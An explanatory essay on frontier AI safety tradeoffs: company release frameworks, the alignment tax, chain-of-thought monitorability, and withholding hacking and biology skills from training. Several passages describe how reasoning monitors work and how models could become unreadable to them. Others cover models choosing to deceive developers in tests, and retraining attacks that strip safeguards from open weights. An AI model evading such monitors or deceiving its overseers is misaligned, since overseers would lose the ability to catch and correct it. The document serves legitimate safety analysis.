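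The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual build-up of risk under a moving baseline "risk creep". If five successive releases each add 15 units of risk to the market, each stays under the limit of 20, but the total rises by 75. A fixed baseline would show the increase, but it could hold back a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards. It also counts harm that withholding can no longer prevent. A developer could use a fixed baseline to track the total and today's market to judge whether withholding something would help. Anthropic partly does this by promising to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

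### What the four frameworks would do

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to introduce unprecedented ones. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of relevant vulnerabilities, so the ability to write exploits would count towards that threshold. OpenAI can respond with refusals, monitoring or access limited to trusted users, without changing the rest of the model. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*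 (2026).

Anthropic requires an explicit judgement on whether benefits justify the risks, but it judges the overall risk and expects to analyse similar models together. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. The invented model would probably pass, and Anthropic would have to catch exploit writing through its separate rules on computer security, as it did with Fable 5.

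Meta has a risk threshold that closely fits exploit writing. Its testers start with simple hacking challenges and allow ten attempts at each. A model that scores 75% in any category gets a provisional rating of high risk. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of only 13% per attempt is enough to reach that score, so the first test is sensitive. The rating becomes final if, for example, the model produces a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. Meta then studies how much the ability helps attackers and defenders, and considers giving defenders special access. This comes close to weighing a single capability gain. Meta's framework also has a section on benefits, but no method for weighing them against risks.

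The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, including one for help with cyberattacks. A model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case before general release. When the company introduced the framework in 2024, it wrote that strict security can slow innovation and reduce access, so the company counts benefits at least as a reason not to overdo precautions.

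| Company | Do benefits count? | Can it restrict one capability? | Who decides? | Result for the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly in the choice of less disruptive safeguards | Yes | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Catches exploit writing |
| Anthropic | Yes, against overall risk | Yes, for example with filters for weapons | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Passes the package |
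| Google DeepMind | As a limit on precautions | Yes | Internal governance bodies | Catches exploit writing if it helps attackers enough |
| Meta | Yes, but without a method | Yes | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Catches exploit writing |

These results assume that exploit writing could lead to a catastrophe. In the earlier example, 50 of its 65 units of expected harm came from the chance of a grid failure that would do 500,000 units of harm. If a unit is a million dollars, the failure would cost $500 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Without the risk of grid failure, exploit writing would still do 15 units of expected harm through ordinary crime for 10 of benefit, but the frameworks cover much larger harms, and companies handle such cases under their everyday usage rules.

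### Can a company refuse a release?

Newman and colleagues argued in June 2025 that developers lack a working way to refuse a release. The frameworks partly support this view. OpenAI's safety group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose different conditions and better safeguards. The listed options don't include recommending that a model never be released, though company leaders make the final decision. In April 2026, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" for its critical level, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for its high level. It also made the levels easier to reach, since a model now only has to contribute substantially to a catastrophe rather than be essential to one.

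Outsiders have little say in release decisions. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its main procedures, but that review doesn't focus on whether its decisions were right. The company requires a full external review of a risk report only when the report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, although a trust that helps oversee the company can ask for one at other times.

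Still, companies do slow down, as OpenAI did when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. A company rarely needs to refuse a whole release because of a single capability gain such as exploit writing. The lack of a way to refuse a release matters more when the danger comes from a combination of abilities, or when no safeguard would keep working after release.

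### Open models

People can often remove a model's safeguards once its weights are published. Meta's testers consider attackers who try to trick a model with prompts, and if Meta plans to publish the weights, they also consider attackers who retrain it. Meta may therefore find a model safe enough to offer online from its own servers but too risky to publish.

Some researchers think precaution of this kind is unfair to open models. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* that rules which look neutral can burden open developers more, because these developers cannot control what other people do with their models. The extra burden partly reflects a real difference in risk. But a framework that measures only risk will leave out the benefits of openness, such as independent inspection, which Meta considers a major advantage.

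Developers of open models benefit most from a baseline that includes models already on the market, because a new open model may add little to the ones people have already downloaded. Risk creep is also hardest to reverse with open models, because each earlier release remains available permanently.

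## How much capability safety measures cost

The third premise is that users lose little when a developer withholds a capability. In the invented example, giving up exploit writing stops being worthwhile once the restriction destroys about 2% of the value of everything else the model does. Researchers have measured this kind of loss since about 2021. They call it the alignment tax, meaning the performance lost, or the extra computing or development needed, to make a model safer. For reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, many call it the safety tax. Published measurements range from a loss of half a model's reasoning score to a slight improvement.

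### Defining the tax

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a difference between two test scores:

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests, taken before and after safety training. If the score drops from 70 to 66, the tax is 4 points, and if it rises from 70 to 71, the tax is −1. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula but counts any improvement as a tax of zero.

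Test points are hard to compare with money. In 2022 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, suggested measuring how much extra computing the safer model needs to regain its old score. If it always has to write two answers and submit the better one, it uses twice the computing, so the extra computing, or tax, is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40% because he counts all four answers instead of the three additional ones.) Extra computing can't recover every loss, because a model that wrongly refuses a harmless question may well refuse it on all four attempts.

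Leike calls the loss of quality a performance tax and distinguishes it from two other taxes. The development tax is the money and effort spent on making the model safe, including researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a safe enough version is ready. Leike roughly guessed that the development tax on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of that tax doesn't depend on the model's size, so it is a smaller share of the cost of a more expensive model. AI agents may reduce the development tax further. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner spent about $4 an hour on each agent that developed safety training, and paid human researchers $150 an hour for their ideas.

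Users mostly notice the performance tax, but a test of maths or general knowledge may miss part of it. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much less useful safety training makes a model on harmless requests, including any that it now refuses. The paper compares each model with a version that had no safety training, because otherwise a poor answer in Swahili might only mean that the model was never good at Swahili.

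### A geometric account

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) proposes a theory of where the loss comes from. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another, so moving the representations along a direction makes the model safer or better at the corresponding task. Safety training can move them only a limited distance, *B*.

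The tax then depends on the angle α between the two directions. If the developer uses the whole movement for safety, safety rises by *B* and capability changes by *B* cos α. Capability stays the same at 90°, improves below 90° (a negative tax), and falls above 90°, for example by half of *B* at 120°.

The developer can also accept a bit less safety to avoid the loss. Young derives the largest safety gain Δ*S* that is possible for any chosen change in capability Δ*C*:

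Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − Δ*C*²)

With capability held constant (Δ*C* = 0), the safety gain is *B* sin α. At α = 120° that is 0.87*B*, so the developer can get 87% of the possible safety gain without losing any capability. Capability falls only if the developer also pursues the remaining 13%.

Young summarises the conflict between safety and capability in a tax rate, which for a single capability is cos² α. Squaring removes the sign, so 60° and 120° both have a rate of 0.25, although safety training improves the capability at 60° and damages it at 120°. Young says a rate of 1 means that any safety gain requires a loss of capability. That is true at 180°, but the rate is also 1 at 0°, where the two rise together. The rate therefore shows how strongly safety and a capability interact, but a developer still has to find out whether safety training helps or hurts the capability.

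Each capability has its own angle, so the same training could damage maths without affecting translation. Model size should matter too, because unrelated directions overlap more by chance in a smaller space. With 100 unrelated capabilities, chance overlap adds an average of 0.1 to the tax rate in 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. This part doesn't shrink if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves remains at any model size.

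Young proposes plotting the capability lost to safety measures on each task against model size. If the loss shrinks as models grow, scaling can solve the problem, and if it levels off, the developer faces a real conflict between safety and that skill. The theory assumes that the model represents safety and capabilities linearly. Earlier work supports this reasonably well for refusals, but it may be too simple for safety as a whole.

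### From InstructGPT to reasoning models

Early measurements were fairly encouraging. InstructGPT became somewhat worse at question answering and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary training text back in. At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues in 2021 and Bai and colleagues in 2022 found that small models lost capability while large ones did not. Lin and colleagues then studied the problem more systematically and, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), found that training on human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tested was merging models by averaging their parameters, though a slight loss remained.

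The result was much worse for reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, a model that other researchers had trained to reason at length, and trained it further on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning before each answer. They then tested the model on competition maths (AIME), very hard science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of maths problems (MATH-500), and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 new prompts.

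| Version of the model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |

The DirectRefusal dataset lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.91 points, leaving it worse at these tests than before it learned to reason. The SafeChain dataset lowered the score by only 7.09 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the prompts. For each percentage point of harmful answers removed, the model lost 0.52 points of reasoning with DirectRefusal and about half as much, 0.24, with SafeChain. However, SafeChain removed far fewer harmful answers overall.

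SafeChain also worked unevenly. On a reasoning model from DeepSeek, it lowered the score on the science questions by 1 point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a third model, LIMO, it lowered the score by 8 points, and harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain, so the examples resembled what the model would have produced itself. The main problem with DirectRefusal may not be that its examples are short, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off.

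These numbers come from an extreme procedure. The safety training came last, included no maths or science to maintain those skills, and took about ten minutes on eight processors. A company selling a product would probably notice a 31-point drop and try another method.

### Results with little or no loss

Several studies from 2026 report much smaller losses, and some report none. Their average scores look good, but each has a catch.

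Sun and colleagues designed SAVeR² to make a reasoning model safer without harming its reasoning. They reward the model for recognising harmful requests, keeping harmful content out of both its reasoning and its answer, keeping the two consistent, and offering useful advice. They mix maths, coding and other problems into the same training. At each step, they also remove any part of the safety update that conflicts with the reasoning update. In Young's picture, this means moving towards safety only at right angles to the capability.

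The average score on five capability tests rose from 45.94 to 47.39 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.50 to 64.82 for one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.35 to 73.84 for one with 14 billion. Average safety scores rose by between 28 and 52 points. But the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.76 to 33.73, a loss of 15%. It also wrongly refused 47.67% of harmless requests, up from 4.67%. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to the training, the rate dropped to 22.33%, still almost five times the original rate. Judging by its safety scores, the version in the capability comparison is the one that refused nearly half of harmless requests.

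The two improved averages are weak evidence of a negative tax, meaning that safety training itself makes models more capable, because these models also got extra practice at maths and code. A fair comparison would be with a model that had the same practice and no safety training. A negative tax is still plausible. Leike noted that safety training sometimes raised benchmark scores, and some of what it teaches, such as paying attention to what a user asked for, should help with ordinary work. When the tax is negative, developers don't have to give up any capability for safety.

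Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using text that included about 1% synthetic articles, stories and papers about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. They then asked each model to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. After further training, the model trained on the synthetic text averaged 45% on seven capability tests, compared with 49% for the ordinary model.

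Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax, but the score on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 85% to 74%. Adding the documents only near the end of the initial training reduced the average drop to 2 points and almost eliminated the drop on ARC Easy, but the general knowledge score fell from 53% to 47% instead. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each model took about 20,000 hours of processor time and Tice and colleagues trained only one of each kind.

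OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on the documents about well-behaved AI, one on documents about badly behaved AI, and one on neither. It then trained all three to reason through maths, coding and question answering. The three versions showed no significant difference in general capability on hard science questions and competitive programming. However, the documents about well-behaved AI didn't meaningfully improve safety in realistic conversations or agent tasks.

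Chen and colleagues used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception and flattery. Each agent had about half an hour of training time per attempt, and an automatic check rejected methods that clearly reduced general knowledge, maths or the ability to follow instructions. The best methods substantially reduced all ten faults, and the headline summary describes capability as largely preserved. General knowledge held steady or improved in eight cases, but the models followed instructions less well in all ten. In five cases, the instruction-following score fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

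These drops passed the check because it used only 200 instruction-following prompts, too few to distinguish a loss of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance. Any one drop could be chance, but if the methods had no effect, ten independent results would all fall only about once in a thousand tries. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because several cases started from the same model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged.

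### Why the measurements disagree

Model size explains some of the early results but not the recent ones. The 7-billion-parameter model lost capability under SAVeR², while smaller and larger ones gained. Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its general knowledge score fell from 86.63 to 85.29. Most of the other recent figures come from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they may be weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

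The training recipe seems to matter more than model size. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested 26 models on survey questions from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive subjects, such as gender equality and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of harmless ones. The paper uses this difference of 11.5 points to measure the safety tax. The tax was not significantly related to model size, but it grew with successive stages of training. OLMo-32B refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after the first stage, 18.6% after the second and 35.7% after the third.

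OLMo-32B's refusals nearly doubled between the second and third stages, but the accuracy of its answers barely changed, slipping from 0.670 to 0.667 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zahraei and colleagues also looked at the probabilities inside models at the moment they refused. These matched the survey data at 0.718 on the same scale, slightly better than the 0.690 for answers the models gave freely. So the models often still had the knowledge but withheld it, a loss that a test would miss if it scored only the answers given. The exact rates are rough because there were only 29 sensitive questions, but GPT-5 had almost no extra refusals and the most accurate answers on sensitive subjects, so it seems possible to make a model safe without high refusal rates.

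The order of training matters too. In the academic experiments of Huang and colleagues, safety training came last, so no later training could restore lost capability. OpenAI's midtraining documents came before the reasoning training, which may have restored any lost capability but also removed much of the documents' effect on behaviour. In production, developers can mix safety examples with other training for months and adjust the mixture until the capability loss is acceptable. Outsiders usually can't measure that loss because they see only the final model and have no version without safety training to compare it with.

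The measured cost also depends on the choice of tests. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that after one kind of preference training, a model's score on an extraction task stayed within 5 points, its score on a JSON task fell a little, and its score on a routing task fell severely. Averaging scores across tasks can hide losses like this, as a comparison of the other studies shows.

| Safety training | Average score before and after | Change in average | Largest loss on one test |
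|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, DirectRefusal | 63.40 → 32.49 | −49% | Competition maths, −67% |
| Huang and colleagues, SafeChain | 63.40 → 56.31 | −11% | Competition maths, −25% |
| Tice and colleagues, documents throughout | 49 → 45 | −8% | Physical common sense, −17% |
| Sun and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 65.50 → 64.82 | −1% | Programming, −15% |
| Sun and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | 73.35 → 73.84 | +1% | General knowledge, −5% |

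If a model's value fell in proportion to its average score, only the two SAVeR² models would stay within the 2% allowance from the invented example. This comparison is very rough, because test scores don't measure value directly and most of this training was meant to prevent many kinds of harm, which would justify a larger loss than a restriction on exploit writing alone. But a developer whose customers mostly write code should worry about the 15%, regardless of the average. Given the mixed evidence, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sensibly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together each time and not assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

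For the third premise, this means that a developer can keep the loss of capability small but can't assume it will be. Safety training is also less precise than filtering the training data or blocking requests with a classifier, though those methods have drawbacks too.

### Paying to keep reasoning readable

Developers may also give up some capability so that people can follow what a model is doing. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before answering or acting. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text and flag signs of bad intent. Developers could probably make some models faster or more capable by letting them do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read.

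*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues for keeping models' reasoning readable. Its argument starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a piece of text, so to carry a long calculation further it has to write something down and read it again. On hard tasks, the text therefore works as the model's memory, and people can usually understand it because models learn from human writing. The most serious misbehaviour, such as sabotage that requires planning, probably needs this sort of extended reasoning.

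Korbak and colleagues think this advantage could easily disappear. Much more training that rewards only correct answers might lead models away from ordinary language. Training the reasoning to look good could make it a less faithful record. New kinds of models that reason at length internally might not need to write any of that reasoning down. The paper therefore recommends that developers measure readability and consider it in decisions about training and release. If readability gets worse during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model, even if the later one is more capable.

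Unreadable reasoning is an unusual capability increment because it does harm only indirectly, by making every other danger harder to catch. Suppose the invented model does 970 units of good a year, and a new design would add 1%, or 9.7 units. If monitoring currently prevents 20 units of harm and would prevent only half as much with the new design, the developer would lose 10 units of protection, slightly more than the gain, and should reject the design. If the improvement were 2%, or 19.4 units, the developer should accept it. The harm that monitoring prevents in real use is much harder to measure than a gain on a benchmark.

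OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures part of the trade-off by comparing models trained with very different amounts of computing. At the same level of capability, a smaller model that reasons for longer is often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons briefly, but it uses more computing in total. If the developer spent that extra computing on longer reasoning by the larger model, it would get slightly more capability but less readable reasoning. OpenAI calls what the developer gives up by choosing the smaller model a monitorability tax.

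In a hypothetical example, a large model solves 70% of a set of tasks with brief reasoning. A smaller model uses three times as much computing to solve the same share. With that much computing, the large model would solve 73%. Choosing the smaller model therefore means giving up 3 percentage points of capability for the same computing, or using 200% more computing for the same capability. OpenAI describes the actual capability loss as small and the gain in monitorability as large, but gives no single figure for either.

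*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind OpenAI's results, scores monitorability by multiplying the share of relevant cases that the monitor catches by the share of remaining cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while random guessing scores 0.25. Across most of the tests, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches models to reason, did not materially reduce monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs. But OpenAI trained each model in the size comparison only once and measured capability only in maths, science and coding, so the monitorability tax could be larger in other areas. The comparison also leaves out the time users spend waiting for the smaller model to finish.

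An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, used the term "monitorability tax" for a different sacrifice, avoiding strong training pressure on the reasoning itself even where that pressure might improve the model.

Developers can reduce how much they give up for safety. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about its work, and reading the reasoning behind its replies, improved monitoring. A developer can reserve this for cases that need a closer look instead of doing it on every request. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training substantially restored the readability of reasoning in models that had lost it, and improved it in some that had not. If this works for the largest models, developers may less often have to choose between capability and readable reasoning.

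Developers should still be willing to give up some readability in a model's reasoning if they gain enough by it. Korbak and colleagues stress that the written reasoning is incomplete, so harmless-looking reasoning doesn't prove that a model is safe. They also think that supervising the reasoning directly might greatly improve behaviour. A small loss of readability could then be worth accepting, and a firm promise to preserve it would make that harder.

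GPT-6 Astra may be the first prominent model to test how much developers value readable reasoning. Forkast reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, and that its reasoning is much less legible than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with recurrent depth passes information through the same layers several times before writing anything, so it can do more work between one piece of text and the next. This is close to what Korbak and colleagues warned about. However, Sify reports that the researcher Sebastian Raschka warned against assuming that the repeated layers make Astra's reasoning hard to read, since nobody has publicly confirmed this. OpenAI says that preserving monitorable reasoning is a core goal of its research and that it is still investigating what its findings on Astra mean for monitoring. Measuring the effect of the repeated layers would require comparing the capability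 and readability of two otherwise identical models, one with the repeated layers and one without.

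## Leaving a dangerous skill out of training

A developer that never teaches a model a dangerous skill doesn't have to suppress it afterwards. This works only if the model can't pick up the skill from everything else it learns, so it directly tests the second premise, that the developer can separate the dangerous part from the rest. Anthropic has tried this with hacking, and several research groups have tried it with biology, where it has worked better.

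### Hacking skills in the Claude models

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and a week later it released the weaker Opus 4.7 to everyone. While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic had experimented with selectively reducing the model's cyber skills. Anthropic didn't explain the method in its announcement or say how much skill the model lost.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company took a simpler approach with Opus 4.8 and then Opus 5, which came out in July, by intentionally not training either model on cyber tasks. This is milder than removing everything about security from the training data. Opus 5 still learned from text on the public internet, which presumably includes plenty of writing about hacking, so it mainly lacked practice with cyber tasks.

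Anthropic tested Opus 5 with its safeguards turned off and compared it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, a stronger model that the public can't use. The OSS-Fuzz test gives the model about 830 entry points into open-source programs, with no hints, and the model must find a flaw and turn it into an attack. In the Firefox 147 test, the model starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found in that version of the browser, and must write an exploit that runs without the browser's sandbox in place. ExploitBench supplies 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, along with the patches that fix them. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole multi-stage attack on a simulated network.

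| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

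Opus 5 is almost level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly behind at exploiting them, which is roughly the division a developer would want. The division is clearest in the Firefox results, where Mythos 5 went from some progress to a working exploit 98% of the time, compared with 60% for Opus 5.

The gap varies a lot between tests. Opus 5 completed less than a third as many exploits as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, but three quarters as many on ExploitBench. The OSS-Fuzz counts are also very small, at 4 for Opus 5 and 13 for Mythos 5. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

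The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a smaller difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. An early version of Opus 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts, which the institute considered comparable to Mythos 5. On a similar network with some basic defences, Opus 5 once reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks from the inside. Its simulated networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so attackers may not need many new exploits. A model that is worse at writing exploits can therefore still be dangerous to organisations with poor security.

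### How much the missing practice explains

Anthropic would need to compare Opus 5 with an otherwise identical model trained on cyber tasks to measure the effect of leaving them out. Mythos 5 is a poor substitute because it differs from Opus 5 in other ways too.

This isn't obvious from the models' overall scores. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability, on which Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, well within the margin of error. The missing practice would be a good explanation for the gap in hacking if the models were equal at everything else, but an index like this can hide a difference in long, open-ended work. Anthropic asked both models to plan a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000 and produce 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first try and nothing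 on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

Writing a complete exploit is also long and fiddly work, so Opus 5 may fall short there for the same reason. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that model size also matters, because larger models seem to gain most on the hardest and most dangerous tasks. The review adds that on ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, Opus 5 does well with two hours but falls behind Mythos 5 when both have six. That would make sense if Opus 5 is weak at long tasks in general, rather than lacking security knowledge.

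Opus 4.8 is a better comparison in one respect, since Anthropic left cyber tasks out of its training too. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131 out of 250 attempts, and complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic attributes the improvement to Opus 5 being more capable in general, and deliberate hacking practice can't explain it because neither model had any. Leaving out the practice may have slowed the growth of the skill, but it didn't stop it.

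### Buying time

Mowshowitz objects that keeping a model small and not training it on cyber tasks "won't work for long", though it can buy some time. Later models support his objection. R&D World reports that Mythos Preview produced a working exploit on 70.8% of Firefox targets and found something on 76.7% of OSS-Fuzz targets. Less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Opus 5 was available to everyone, with filters. It was slightly better than Mythos Preview at finding flaws and about three quarters as good at the Firefox exploits.

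The gap between Opus and Mythos models closed soon afterwards. At the start of September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic reported for it. If Anthropic also left cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training, the gap between Opus 5 and the strongest models lasted about two months. Otherwise, its results don't show how long the effect of leaving them out lasts.

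Smaller models are catching up too. Anthropic considered Sonnet 5, from its mid-sized line, so much weaker than Mythos 5 at hacking that it needed only the lighter safeguards of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. By 28 September, its successor, Sonnet 5.5, had become the first Sonnet to ship with the stricter hacking safeguards of Anthropic's strongest models, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026).

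Leaving a skill out of training can be worthwhile even if it works for only a few months. In the invented example, withholding exploit writing brings a net gain of 19.25 units a year. If omitting the skill from training worked equally well but only for four months, the developer would still gain about 6.4 units. Some of the harm would only be postponed, because attackers can wait for the next model. But any flaws that maintainers find and repair in that time stay fixed. Opus 5 is well suited to this work because it finds flaws almost as well as Mythos 5, and anyone can use it to look for them in source code.

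### Less blocking for everyone else

Ordinary users benefit immediately when a model is weaker at a dangerous skill, because the developer can block fewer of their requests. Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. At that rate, a programmer who was blocked 20 times a month with Fable 5 would be blocked about three times with Opus 5.

Under the decision rule, a weaker skill justifies less blocking. With the usual figures, a filter against exploit writing is worth having if it destroys less than 19.25 units of harmless usefulness. If the model is only half as useful for exploits, halving both the harm and the benefit, that limit drops to about 9.6. A broad filter that made sense for the stronger model could then be worse than no filter.

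It isn't clear how much of the 85% is due to the weaker skill. Some of it comes from Anthropic's decision to let Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 later got the same permission, so a weak exploit skill can't have been essential to that decision. Mowshowitz suspects that the classifiers also improved considerably, and notes that their trigger rate on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%.

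Opus 5.5 supports the link between skill and blocking more directly. It is a much better model than Opus 5 and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. Anthropic kept the same rules as for Opus 5 but, citing the new model's capabilities, temporarily chose a wider safety margin, so the filters again blocked more harmless requests.

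Leaving a skill out also affects every user equally. Anthropic can lift the filters on Opus 5 for professional testers whose identity it has checked, but the model is still worse than Mythos 5 at the exploits they need. A developer that wants to offer them that skill has to keep a second, more capable model, as Anthropic does.

### Filtering biology out of the training text

Researchers have gone further in biology by removing the text a model would learn dangerous skills from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the others on data with most documents on dual-use biology removed.

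The filter has two stages. The first is a list of suspicious terms, which another AI model compiled from about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. The second stage is a classifier that checks the remaining documents and removes those that seem to be about the dangerous subjects. Training a new model is expensive, but filtering adds little to that expense, because running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

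O'Brien and colleagues also tried a cruder filter that skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms. In the last phase of training, which uses a larger share of scientific text, the crude filter removed 9.36% of documents and the two-stage filter removed 4.96%. So the classifier classified almost half of the documents flagged by the word list as harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology, genetic engineering and bioterrorism. The answers aren't dangerous in themselves, but people who know them probably know related things that are. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version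 in which the model judges each answer separately, without comparing it to the others.

On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with "circuit breaking", a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Filtering did not lower scores on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

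Anthropic reported a smaller effect in 2025, when it filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. The filtering cut the model's margin over random guessing by about a third on a test of harmful knowledge, and had little effect on harmless abilities.

### Can people put the knowledge back?

Filtering has its greatest advantage in open-weight models, which need safeguards that survive retraining. People can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of biology text they had filtered out. The filtered models still substantially resisted this retraining, and did so better than models with the other defences. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change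 the filtered models' lack of biology knowledge.

This is a strong result, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost perhaps a hundred dollars to rent. A government or a well-funded group could spend thousands of times more and collect better data. Filtering therefore seems most useful against people with little money or expertise, who are also the people a model would help most.

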